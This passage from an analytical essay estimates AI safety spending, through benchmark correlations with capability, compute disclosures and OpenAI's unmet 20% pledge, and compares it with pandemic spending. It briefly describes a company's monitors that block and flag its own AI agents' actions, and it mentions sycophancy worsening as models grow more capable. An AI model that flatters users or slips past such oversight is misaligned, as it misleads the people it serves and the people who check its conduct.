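| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
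| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

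For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. By that standard, MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, is much like another capability test. One market tracker counted LMArena, which now runs the Chatbot Arena ranking, as an AI safety company.

Ren and colleagues also examined 27 base models, most of which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Among these, MT-Bench correlated with capability at 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. A developer could improve its results on this "alignment" test just by building a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, about as strongly among base models as among chat models, so training with human feedback can't be the whole explanation.

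The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One popular measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1%. Write c for the model's stated confidence and P for the fraction of answers it gets right at that confidence. The Brier score is then the sum of two terms:

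average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more accurate, so its lower (better) score makes it look much better calibrated.

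Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capability and compute. They wanted developers of new benchmarks to report how the scores correlate with capability, and they defined safety research as work towards goals that researchers can separate empirically from general advances in capability. This definition is close to the exclusion rule, although it applies to goals and benchmarks rather than to every side effect of a project.

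Ren and colleagues also gave three reasons why research may be wrongly labeled as safety work. People assume that research from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher must be about safety. Companies want to look responsible. Grant applicants have an incentive to describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. All three would inflate a count based on main purpose, since it relies on what funders and researchers say about their aims. As an example of a misleading safety claim, Ren and colleagues cited Google DeepMind, which had reported one version of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. Scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

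One objection to drawing conclusions about research from these correlations is that a high correlation may reflect a problem with the benchmark rather than with the field. Alignment researchers worry about rare cases in which a capable model pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, and a test of which answers people like wouldn't reveal that. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, saying that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against using MT-Bench to measure safety than against paying for alignment research.

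Another objection is that part of the correlation between capability and safety scores may reflect deliberate safety work, because the companies with the most compute also do the most safety training. TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 69.7% among base models, which weakens this objection.

A researcher can also test a safety technique on one fixed model, so that differences in general capability don't affect the result. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely keep to such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, early measures controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Their warning is fair for public leaderboards, but an analyst deciding how to count a particular project can still ask for the result on a fixed model.

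The figures are also old, covering models from 2024 and before, and Ren and colleagues advised checking the correlations again as developers adopt new training techniques. The study didn't cover interpretability, one of the three kinds of work where the line is hardest to draw, because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

Even with new data, an analyst couldn't turn these correlations into inclusion weights. An 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA doesn't mean that 18.8% of the cost of research on truthfulness is safety spending. The correlation describes how models rank, not what anyone paid for or why. The clearest example is the weapons test, where the correlation is strong because models that know more in general also know more that is dangerous. Removing the dangerous knowledge is still plainly safety work. An analyst can use the study as a reason to look more closely at a project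 whose only evidence of progress on safety is a better score on a benchmark like MT-Bench.

### Definitions written to limit AI development

The question of what counts as capability work became more practical in November 2026, because several researchers wanted to limit such work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses "pacing" to mean intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. Companies would first report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to customers. They could then limit the share that makes AI more capable, but they would need a rule for classifying work that improves both safety and capability. Anthropic, which already publishes how it allocates its compute, also has to decide how to classify this work.

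Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if it also benefits safety. This applies the exclusion rule to compute instead of money. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models to support any of these. Training on human feedback would almost always count as capability work, and so would interpretability research that led to better training methods.

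Dean and Larsen define non-capability research as having "minimal" side effects on capability, which is looser than having none. A test for dangerous abilities from which the development team learned a little could be counted either way. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little so long as companies can't use compute from the non-capability category in ways that greatly improve capability.

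Westover and Sheffield first consider counting everything an AI company does as capability work. This would be even simpler, and it would be hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capability total. They would consider adding either category back if people found the definition too hard to apply.

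They would rather wrongly exclude safety work than wrongly admit capability work. That preference suits a limit, but not an estimate of society's effort, because missing $100 million of safety work distorts the total as much as adding $100 million of product work.

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to non-capability research. If the capability research deserved an average safety weight of one sixteenth, it would add another 4 percentage points, and the strict rule would have missed half of the company's safety research. Partial credit could produce an equally large error in the other direction. If the capability research deserved no weight, an analyst who gave it one sixteenth would double the safety total by counting ordinary product development.

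Whether a company meets a target for safety spending depends on the same weights. Gan cites a 2024 call for AI developers to devote at least a third of their research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The company in the example devotes about 6% of its research compute to non-capability work. If an analyst gave its capability research an average safety weight of about 0.29, the company would reach a third without changing its research.

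The two proposals also leave gaps that matter when totaling safety spending, though not when setting a limit. Work outside the capability category includes answering customers' questions and, in Westover and Sheffield's scheme, some product development, so an analyst would have to sort it again to identify the safety work. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is sensible when the aim is to slow down AI development. But a count of money should include the salary of a mathematician who works on alignment with a laptop.

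Limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses, would classify the same work in yet another way. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Training on human feedback comes later, so it wouldn't affect that measure, even though the same stage of training teaches models to write code. Dean and Larsen would count nearly all of that training as capability work.

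Westover and Sheffield say their definition is not meant to be a perfect measure of which activities improve capability, so it would be unfair to criticise them for a poor estimate of safety spending. An analyst can still use the strict rule to calculate a minimum amount of safety work, by excluding everything with a commercial side benefit. But a ratio comparing safety with climate or pandemic spending would need to apply the same rule to both sides. A solar farm sells electricity and a vaccine manufacturer makes a profit, so excluding anything with a second benefit would remove much of the climate and pandemic totals as well.

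## What AI companies' own figures cover

AI companies describe their safety effort in staff, compute or money. A headcount leaves out the chips that researchers use, and a share of compute leaves out their salaries. Company accounts cover spending on both, but may not show how much of it went to safety. The assumptions used to convert any of these figures into dollars spent on safety can affect the total more than the figure itself.

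### An old estimate based on staff

McAleese's estimate that AI companies spend $32 million a year on safety comes from a simple model:

cost = safety staff × average salary × 2

McAleese's estimate covers the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller start-up, and is based on what those teams would cost at non-profits. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to an employee's salary. To include other costs as well, McAleese multiplied salaries by two, a rule of thumb that falls between the multipliers of 1.6 and 3.3 from two non-profits' tax returns. With uncertainty in the inputs included, the estimate ranges from $19 million to $54 million.

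$32 million implies $16 million in salaries. Multipliers of 1.6 and 3.3 would give $26 million and $53 million, so uncertainty about the multiplier alone could explain most of the range.

The inputs are also out of date. Anthropic had raised a little over $7 billion when McAleese described the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at $141 billion, enough to pay for a much larger safety team. At OpenAI, the two leaders of its main team for the safety of very advanced AI resigned in May 2024, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left. A departure lowers the model's total only if the researcher leaves the companies in the model, for example to join a university.

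Staff numbers are also a weaker measure of the amount of research than they used to be. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). People mostly supervise the work that Claude leads, so a team of the same size can do more research while spending more on chips.

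The model probably underestimated compute spending even when it was new. If salaries were $16 million and taxes and benefits another $4.8 million, only $11.2 million was left for the offices, travel, events and compute of four companies' safety teams. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $11.2 million every five and a half hours, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). McAleese called the estimate conservative because AI companies spend far more on compute than the non-profits used to derive the multiplier.

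### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic published its compute shares on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore help to enforce a slowdown.

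Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety research between 13 and 20 July. Among only the research that AI systems carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

These two percentages imply that AI-driven work used at most about half of the research compute. If it had used half, its safety projects alone (12% of 50%) would account for the whole 6%, leaving no safety research anywhere else. If it used a quarter, safety made up 4% of the other three quarters. Safety's share may be higher in AI-driven work because safety projects involve more running of existing models, which AI agents can do by themselves, and fewer of the huge training runs that use most of the chips.

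The overall share could also rise just because AI does more of the research. Suppose AI-driven work grew from a quarter to half of research compute, while safety stayed at 12% of that work and 4% of the rest. Safety's overall share would rise from 6% to 8%, even though nobody had given it a higher priority within either kind of research.

Two of Anthropic's counting rules lower its published figures. The company excluded work that advances both safety and capability from its count of safety research, which is the strict rule that Westover and Sheffield prefer for limiting capability research. It also left out the compute for its misuse classifiers, the models that check for dangerous requests. IT之家 reports that Anthropic describes the percentages as conservative for these reasons.

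In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, safeguard classifiers use 4% of all compute, as much as non-capability research does, so including them would double the safety total. Anthropic's classifiers may use a larger or smaller share. Filters against requests for biological weapons pass both the purpose test and the effect test, so a count of catastrophic-risk spending should include at least the cost of those filters.

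Monitoring the company's own AI agents raises a similar question. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system reviews agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. A headcount would therefore include a few reviewers but miss the automatic checks, which would all appear in a compute log. The checks reduce the risk of an agent doing serious damage, but they also let the company give its agents more work, so an analyst could reasonably class them as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of using AI.

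Anthropic warns against reading the compute share as a measure of its overall commitment to safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A safety team could have all the chips it can use and still account for a small percentage of the total. The company also calls the measurements prototypes and says comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to its internal risk teams'.

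A single week is also a small sample. Anthropic presents its figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if developers coordinate a slowdown. The safety share could also change while the amount of safety research stays the same. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and capability research normally uses 94, so the safety share is 6%. If capability research needs only 54 units in the week after a big training run, the share rises to 10%. Averaging over several months would remove most of this noise.

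Independent checks would help, though perhaps less with the safety share than with the total for capability research. Lifland wants third-party auditors to verify companies' compute reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it may be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research, which takes 64% in their example, but not to check a safety share of 4%, because the error could be larger than the share itself. They also suggest that companies publish descriptions of around 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. This seems more useful for checking the safety share, because readers could judge how much of the work was really about safety.

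### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to safety work. The pledge excluded compute secured later, so it amounts to much less than 20% of the company's compute today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, but even a large error would leave the 2023 amount far below the latest one.

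It was never clear how much the pledge required each year. Quartz reported that a source familiar with the team had told Fortune that OpenAI hadn't settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference.

A rough price per chip converts both readings into dollars. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and had the equivalent of about one million H100s on average, so each cost about $16,000 for the year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 count used a figure of $300,000 per company safety researcher, enough to rent about 19 H100s for a year.

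| Compute for safety | H100-equivalents | Annual cost at 2025 prices | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount in every year | 20,000 | $320m | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount in every year | 5,000 | $80m | 0.3% |
| 1–2% of the 2023 amount | 1,000–2,000 | $16–32m | 0.06–0.12% |

The table uses the stock at the end of 2023. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge was worth more.

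On the generous reading, the pledge would have cost as much as employing almost 1,100 researchers, about the size of the whole AI safety field in 2025 by McAleese's count. Its cost would have been ten times McAleese's estimate for all four companies, or two and a half times that estimate even on the smaller reading.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the compute it was promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even though its total compute budget never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after making the pledge. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received only 1–2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that was 1–2%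 of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, as in the last row of the table, it fell well short of even the 5% reading.

OpenAI says in its defence that it hadn't promised the compute to that team. In a 2024 letter, the company described its commitment as one to AI safety. Gan describes the 2023 pledge as one to superintelligence alignment, a much narrower field. If any safety work counts, OpenAI could include misuse filters or part of its training on human feedback, and might meet the target without changing its plans. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still keep this broader version of it, but outsiders would need a log of the company's compute to check.

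An analyst shouldn't include the 20% in a spending total for any year. It was a pledge, and the best evidence suggests that OpenAI gave only a small part of it to the team it seemed to be meant for.

### Turning a share of compute into dollars

Company accounts provide the missing cost figure. Anthropic had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

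The filing also shows why the purpose test works badly for a whole company and makes more sense for individual projects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, in this case to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An analyst who read that purpose as declaring safety a main aim could count every dollar Anthropic spends as safety spending, including what it spends on chips to serve customers.

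A document written for investors is also not a neutral guide to a company's safety effort. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. Facebook had the opposite incentive, to play up its safety effort, when it announced that it had spent $13 billion on safety and security.

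The accounts are more useful for measuring total compute spending. The $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 agrees with earlier reports, cited by Epoch AI, that Anthropic's compute spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

The next step is to find how much of the bill was for research, since Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. Gan reports that one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, apparently Anthropic's, put at least 73% of compute spending outside paying customers. Taking 73% gives about $6.5 billion for the half-year, 6% of that is about $390 million, and doubling it gives an annual figure:

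$8.945bn × 0.73 × 0.06 × 2 ≈ $780m

This assumes that an hour on a chip costs the same whatever the chip is used for. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", shared among research, model development, customers and internal use, which supports using an average price. If safety researchers mostly use older chips, their compute would cost less than average.

The 73% is probably too high for research alone, because compute that doesn't serve paying customers can also be idle or used for other internal purposes. In Dean and Larsen's example, 81% of compute doesn't serve customers, but only 68% goes to research. The same ratio would put Anthropic's research share at about 61% and lower the annual safety figure to $660 million.

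Using the wrong base can make a much bigger difference.

| Base for the 6% | Size of the base, first half of 2026 | Annual safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, if it was 61% of the total | $5.5bn | $660m |
| All compute not serving paying customers | $6.5bn | $780m |
| All compute | $8.9bn | $1,070m |
| All costs | $12.4bn | $1,490m |

The $12.4 billion for all costs is a very rough estimate. It is Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.286 billion minus the $3.9 billion of positive cash flow that Mowshowitz reports, and cash flow can differ from profit, for example if customers pay in advance. Only the upper two rows apply the 6% to roughly what it measures. The lower two assume that safety takes the same share of customer service, or of salaries and marketing, as it does of research.

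The same $780 million is 6% of research compute, 4.4% of all compute and about 3% of all costs. Two companies doing the same amount of safety research could therefore publish 6% and 3% if one divided by research compute and the other by all costs. The 12% figure describes only the AI-driven part of research compute, so applying it to all research compute would double the result to almost $1.6 billion.

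The safety part of Anthropic's compute bill will probably exceed $780 million in calendar year 2026, because the bill was growing quickly. Even if spending stayed at $6 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, the full bill would be about $21 billion and the safety part about $920 million, assuming one week in July represents the whole year.

Salaries would add to this, but probably by less than the compute spending. Even 200 safety researchers at an assumed $1 million each, including benefits, would add $200 million, so the company would spend almost four dollars on compute for every dollar on staff. McAleese's multiplier adds only 70 cents per dollar of salary for compute, offices, travel and events combined.

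### Company compute beside the grants

Anthropic's $780 million is more than the $566 million in AI safety grants recorded for 2025, and 42–65% of the $1.2–1.85 billion in grants expected for 2026. Adding it to the 2026 grants would lower the ratio of pandemic to AI safety spending from 70–108 to 49–66, again holding pandemic spending at $130 billion. One company's unpublished dollar figure therefore affects the comparison more than most of the disputes over grant records do.

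OpenAI could matter even more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so each percentage point is $500 million. At 1% for safety, OpenAI would spend nearly as much on safety compute as all the recorded grant-makers gave in 2025. At Anthropic's 4.4%, it would spend $2.2 billion, but there is no good reason to assume the two companies have the same share. The 1–2% reported for OpenAI's old team doesn't establish OpenAI's current share either, because it describes one team that closed in 2024, when the company had a fraction of its present compute.

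Some of this spending may not belong next to philanthropic grants. Anthropic's strict treatment of mixed-purpose work suggests that the 6% is mostly research with little direct benefit to its products. But a company that sells AI also gains from avoiding a disaster, so it might fund some of the same research without any charitable aim. The additional-funding rule would exclude that part. If the climate total leaves out private finance, a matched AI safety total has to leave out all company spending.

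One could instead argue that $780 million is far too low, because it excludes the revenue that the same chips could have earned from paying customers. Gan notes that Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. If paying customers used 27% of the compute, they brought in about $6.70 for every dollar spent on the chips that served them. At that rate, the compute used for safety could have earned around $5 billion a year.

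That figure overstates the revenue lost to safety, because extra customers would probably pay less than existing ones and serving them would need more than chips. Like Jones's figure for Covid-19, it also measures lost income rather than a budget. The amount the company paid for the chips is a better match for a ratio of annual budgets.

### Why a share can fall while the work stays the same

A lower safety share doesn't necessarily mean less safety research. Suppose a company runs 100 safety experiments that use 6 units of compute, while capability research uses 94. If its engineers halve the compute those experiments need, the safety share falls from 6% to 3.1% and safety spending falls by half, but the researchers still run all 100 experiments and learn just as much. A company trying to hit a 6% target would have a reason to reject the improvement or to run experiments it didn't need.

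Growth elsewhere in the company can also lower safety's share without any cut to safety resources. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. A safety team that started with 6% of the total and kept the same amount of compute would have had 1.5% after one year and less than 0.4% after two. The smaller share could still be a warning if the risks grow along with the models.

The share can also exaggerate an increase. Dean and Larsen's second example shows the same company after a slowdown, with capability research cut from 64% of compute to 19% and non-capability research raised from 4% to 11%. Non-capability research's share of research compute rises from about 6% to 37%, although the number of chips used for it less than triples.

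Dollar totals avoid the problem of a changing base, but they depend on the price of chips. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, computing that cost $100 million one year would cost about $77 million the next, so spending on it would fall by almost a quarter even if the amount of research stayed the same. In 2026, a shortage of compute instead raised the price of GPU-hours by around 30%, so a team renting at market rates would have had to spend that much more to run the same experiments.

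## What counts as pandemic spending

Company compute could add several hundred million dollars to the AI safety total for 2026. The pandemic total is far less certain. It is under $100 million a year if it includes only the most promising work against the worst outbreaks, and more than $10 trillion if it includes all the health care that might detect or treat one.

| What the total includes | Annual spending | Year | Multiple of the row above | Closest AI counterpart |
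|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work aimed at globally catastrophic outbreaks | under $100m | around 2024 | – | Grants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI |
| Plus research on emerging infectious diseases | up to $4bn | 2024 | about 40 | Safety research of all kinds |
| Plus preparedness programmes | about $130bn | 2024 | about 33 | Model testing, misuse filters, security, incident reporting |
| Plus general health systems | $10.6tn | 2023 | about 80 | None |
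| Plus emergency response | about $150bn extra | 2021 | 1.01 (2.2 if added to preparedness alone) | None so far |

Moving from catastrophic outbreaks to all health care multiplies the total by about 100,000.

### Catastrophic outbreaks and dedicated biodefence

80,000 Hours' estimate of under $100 million covers only the efforts that seem most effective against worst-case pandemics. The total for AI safety grants includes grants regardless of how effective they seem, so comparing the two makes AI safety look better funded than it is. A matched comparison would either leave out AI grants that seem ineffective or add pandemic programmes that target catastrophic pandemics ineffectively.

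American budgets give some idea of how much a count by declared aim could add. Sell and Watson (2013) found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the proposed 2014 federal budget. Programmes with no other objective made up $835 million (12%), and the other $5.86 billion was for programmes that also served science, public health, health care or national security. The $835 million, for the United States alone, was more than eight times the worldwide figure from 80,000 Hours, though not all of it was for catastrophic outbreaks, since biodefence includes protection against anthrax.

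The programmes with several goals raise the same problem as AI research that improves both safety and capability. With an inclusion weight w for those programmes, the American total is

$835m + w × $5,860m

which gives $1.4 billion if w is 0.1, $3.8 billion if it is 0.5 and $6.7 billion if it is 1. Anthropic left mixed-purpose work out of its safety share, so the match for its 6% is a w of zero.

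The Office of Management and Budget (2023), which prepares the president's budget, now has to analyse federal biodefence programmes every year and combine them in one budget submission. The law that requires this also defines biodefence. A fixed definition should make it easier to compare one year with the next, but an analyst still has to choose what to count as pandemic spending.

### Research on emerging diseases

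The main source of data on research spending is G-FINDER, a survey of funders by Policy Cures Research, a think tank now called Impact Global Health. Its report on emerging infectious diseases covers basic research and products such as vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, according to Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020). The diseases include Ebola, Zika, coronaviruses and "Disease X", a placeholder for a threat nobody has identified yet. *Funding for research on cryptococcal disease*, which uses the survey's data, says G-FINDER follows products from the laboratory through clinical trials to studies after approval, but doesn't include every type of product for every disease. Buying finished vaccine for a stockpile counts as preparedness spending rather than research.

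Money for Disease X goes to platform technologies, which scientists can adapt to a new pathogen. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard Report* finds that this funding has been rising. Of all the research in G-FINDER, Disease X research probably belongs most clearly in a narrow count of pandemic spending.

G-FINDER reports spending on neglected diseases separately, and mistakenly including it could double the research total. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts that spending at $4.17 billion in 2023. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis receive most of it. HIV caused a pandemic, but a better HIV drug would do little against an unknown respiratory virus.

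Subtracting spending on neglected diseases from total spending on global health research gives a rough figure for research on emerging diseases. *Health R&D financing in Africa*, by the global health non-profit PATH, puts that total at just over $8 billion in 2024, with about half going to neglected diseases. That leaves at most about $4 billion for emerging diseases, and less if the total includes other areas of health.

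Research spending was much smaller before Covid-19. *Which roads lead to access?*, a study of Covid-19 vaccine development, reports that the United States provided $3.4 billion for research on emerging diseases in 2014–2019, or 63% of the world's total. That implies about $5.4 billion worldwide, or $0.9 billion a year. Adding research at that rate would multiply the catastrophic-outbreak total by 9 instead of 40.

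Another tracker, Pandemic PACT, lists individual grants. On 1 March 2025 it held 20,362 grants from 326 funders in 58 countries, according to *Living mapping review of global research funding for pandemic-prone infectious diseases*, by Furst, Antonio and colleagues. Pandemic PACT's annual figures should be read with care because they count the whole of an award in the year it starts. A larger version of the review, *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*, adds that a grant covering several diseases may be counted in full under each one. Adding up the disease totals would therefore overstate funding, though probably only modestly, since only 9% of the grants with known amounts cover more than one disease.

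Few researchers on emerging diseases need to have a global catastrophe in mind, so a comparable definition of AI safety spending has to include work regardless of motive, such as university research on robustness and fairness as well as alignment grants. The funders also differ. The public sector paid for 77% of research on emerging diseases in 2014–2019, so leaving out companies would remove less than a quarter of it. Leaving out companies from AI safety spending would remove Anthropic's estimated $780 million of safety compute, which is 30–39% of the combined total for Anthropic and the 2026 grants.

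### Preparedness programmes

Preparedness covers what governments do before an outbreak and in its early stages, such as running laboratories and watching for unusual diseases. The G20 High Level Independent Panel, which advises the G20 group of large economies on pandemic finance, puts worldwide spending at $113 billion in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022 in its report *Closing the Deal* (2025). These totals come from an analysis by the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That analysis, which appears in the OECD's *Smart spending to combat global health threats*, treats research on infectious diseases as a separate category, so adding the $4 billion of research to these totals shouldn't count much of it twice. The addition would raise a total of $130 billion by only 3%.

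The OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* uses a broad definition that includes some immunisation programmes as well as disease surveillance and national laboratories. On that definition, the United States spent $279 per person in 2023 and Germany $209, or about $93 billion and $17 billion in total. Together, that is 85% of the $130 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for the whole world in 2024. Unless spending collapsed in 2024, the $130 billion must be based on a narrower definition. On the OECD's definition, the world total is probably well above $130 billion, which would make any ratio of pandemic to AI safety spending based on that figure too low.

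The 2014 US budget included about $21 per person for biodefence. Vaccination and other routine public health work presumably account for most of the difference between that and $279.

Even closely related sources disagree about pandemic spending. For high-income countries in 2022, the OECD gives $96 per person and the G20 High Level Independent Panel gives $122. Across roughly 1.25 billion people, the difference would be more than $30 billion, many times the total AI safety grants that funders expect to make in 2026. The two sources may simply average countries or adjust prices differently.

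A lot of preparedness spending also pays for ordinary health care. In *Bridging Financing Gaps for Pandemic Preparedness*, a WHO presentation, Chalkidou (2025) gives the example of machines that diagnose tuberculosis, which help patients now and strengthen the laboratories that would have to identify a new pathogen. Chalkidou also warns that not all preparedness spending is additional. Foreign aid for preparedness grew by an average of 32.3% a year in 2020–2022 while aid for basic health care fell by 15% a year, but Chalkidou notes that the preparedness figures include Covid-19 money and some relabelling. If a donor relabels a clinic's budget as preparedness, reported preparedness spending can rise without any change at the clinic.

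Which AI spending is comparable depends on how much of this routine work is counted as pandemic spending. Laboratories that look for new pathogens resemble government institutes that test new AI models, and disease surveillance resembles AI incident reporting. Routine vaccination is more like everyday computer security, since both deal mostly with known threats. An analyst who counts all the vaccination in the OECD's figures should therefore be willing to count much of the $51.3 billion that Gartner forecast for AI cybersecurity in 2026, though leaving out most of both would be more sensible.

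Preparedness spending also has a gap between pledges and payments. Cameron (2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, has raised about $3 billion in pledges and awarded $885 million in grants since its launch in November 2022. The awards come to less than $300 million a year, and projects may not have spent all of that money yet. The fund also credits its grants with "unlocking" $6 billion from others, but adding that to a worldwide total would double-count any money from health budgets already included. Chalkidou also objects that a ratio of outside money to grants doesn't prove that the grants caused the investment.

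### Estimated needs

Reports on pandemic finance often focus on what the world ought to spend. WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs* (2022) describes a complete system with five parts, including surveillance, research and resilient health services. It puts the annual need at $31.1 billion, of which at least $10.5 billion would have to be new international money.

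The $31.1 billion need is about a quarter of what the world was already spending in 2016, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Using $31.1 billion as the pandemic total would be wrong both because it is a target, not actual spending, and because it rests on a much narrower definition than the 2016 figure.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel sets higher minimums. It wants each country to spend 0.1–0.2% of GDP, or $110–220 billion a year worldwide, including $15 billion of international money for shared defences. It also wants richer countries to devote 0.5–1% of their security and defence budgets to biological threats, or $12–25 billion a year. The panel admits that data on current spending are scarce, and says that spending just over $100 billion a year in 2016–2020 left the world largely unprepared. These benchmarks help in judging a budget, but none belongs in C.

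CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that American agencies proposed $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027–2029, while flat funding would provide $20 billion. If funding stays flat, counting the request as spending would overstate the total by a factor of 2.7. The plan also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, so neither amount is purely for pandemics. The College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026) reports another shortfall, of $66.9 billion through 2031. Its period overlaps with the first plan's, so the two shortfalls shouldn't be added.

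### Hospitals

Hospital spending is the hardest to classify. A doctor who notices a strange pneumonia may be the first person to detect a pandemic, and intensive care saves lives once it spreads. But most of the $10.6 trillion the world spent on health in 2023 (WHO, *From Surge to Slowdown*, 2025) would be needed even without pandemics, for births, broken bones, cancer and heart disease.

Hospitals meet the effect test but not the purpose test, so the pandemic spending total depends heavily on what share of health spending is counted. Counting 1% adds $106 billion, nearly doubling the preparedness total. There is little evidence for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

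AI safety has no equivalent institution. The nearest thing is society's general ability to cope when computers fail or someone misuses them, which includes IT departments, emergency services and hospitals themselves. If an AI system helped someone release a virus or shut down a power grid, the same hospitals would treat the victims. An analyst who counts part of the hospital budget as pandemic spending therefore has a reason to count it as AI safety spending too. With H for the shared amount, the ratio becomes

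R = (C + H) / (S + H)

As H grows, R approaches 1 whatever the values of C and S. If C is $130 billion and S is $1.5 billion, raising H from zero to $106 billion lowers R from 87 to about 2, even though the change adds no information about either risk.

A better comparison leaves hospitals out of both totals and counts only the extra cost of preparing them for an outbreak, such as spare beds or a reserve of trained staff. The WHO's health accounts help because their preventive care category includes surveillance and preparation for emergencies. In an OECD analysis, Morgan estimates that preparing rich countries' health systems for a crisis would cost another $627 billion, about half of it for staff. This figure covers the right kind of cost, but it is another estimate of need rather than actual spending. The AI equivalent would be the extra money that utilities and banks spend on backups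 in case AI systems fail or attack them, which would be just as hard to find in their accounts.

### Years with a pandemic in them

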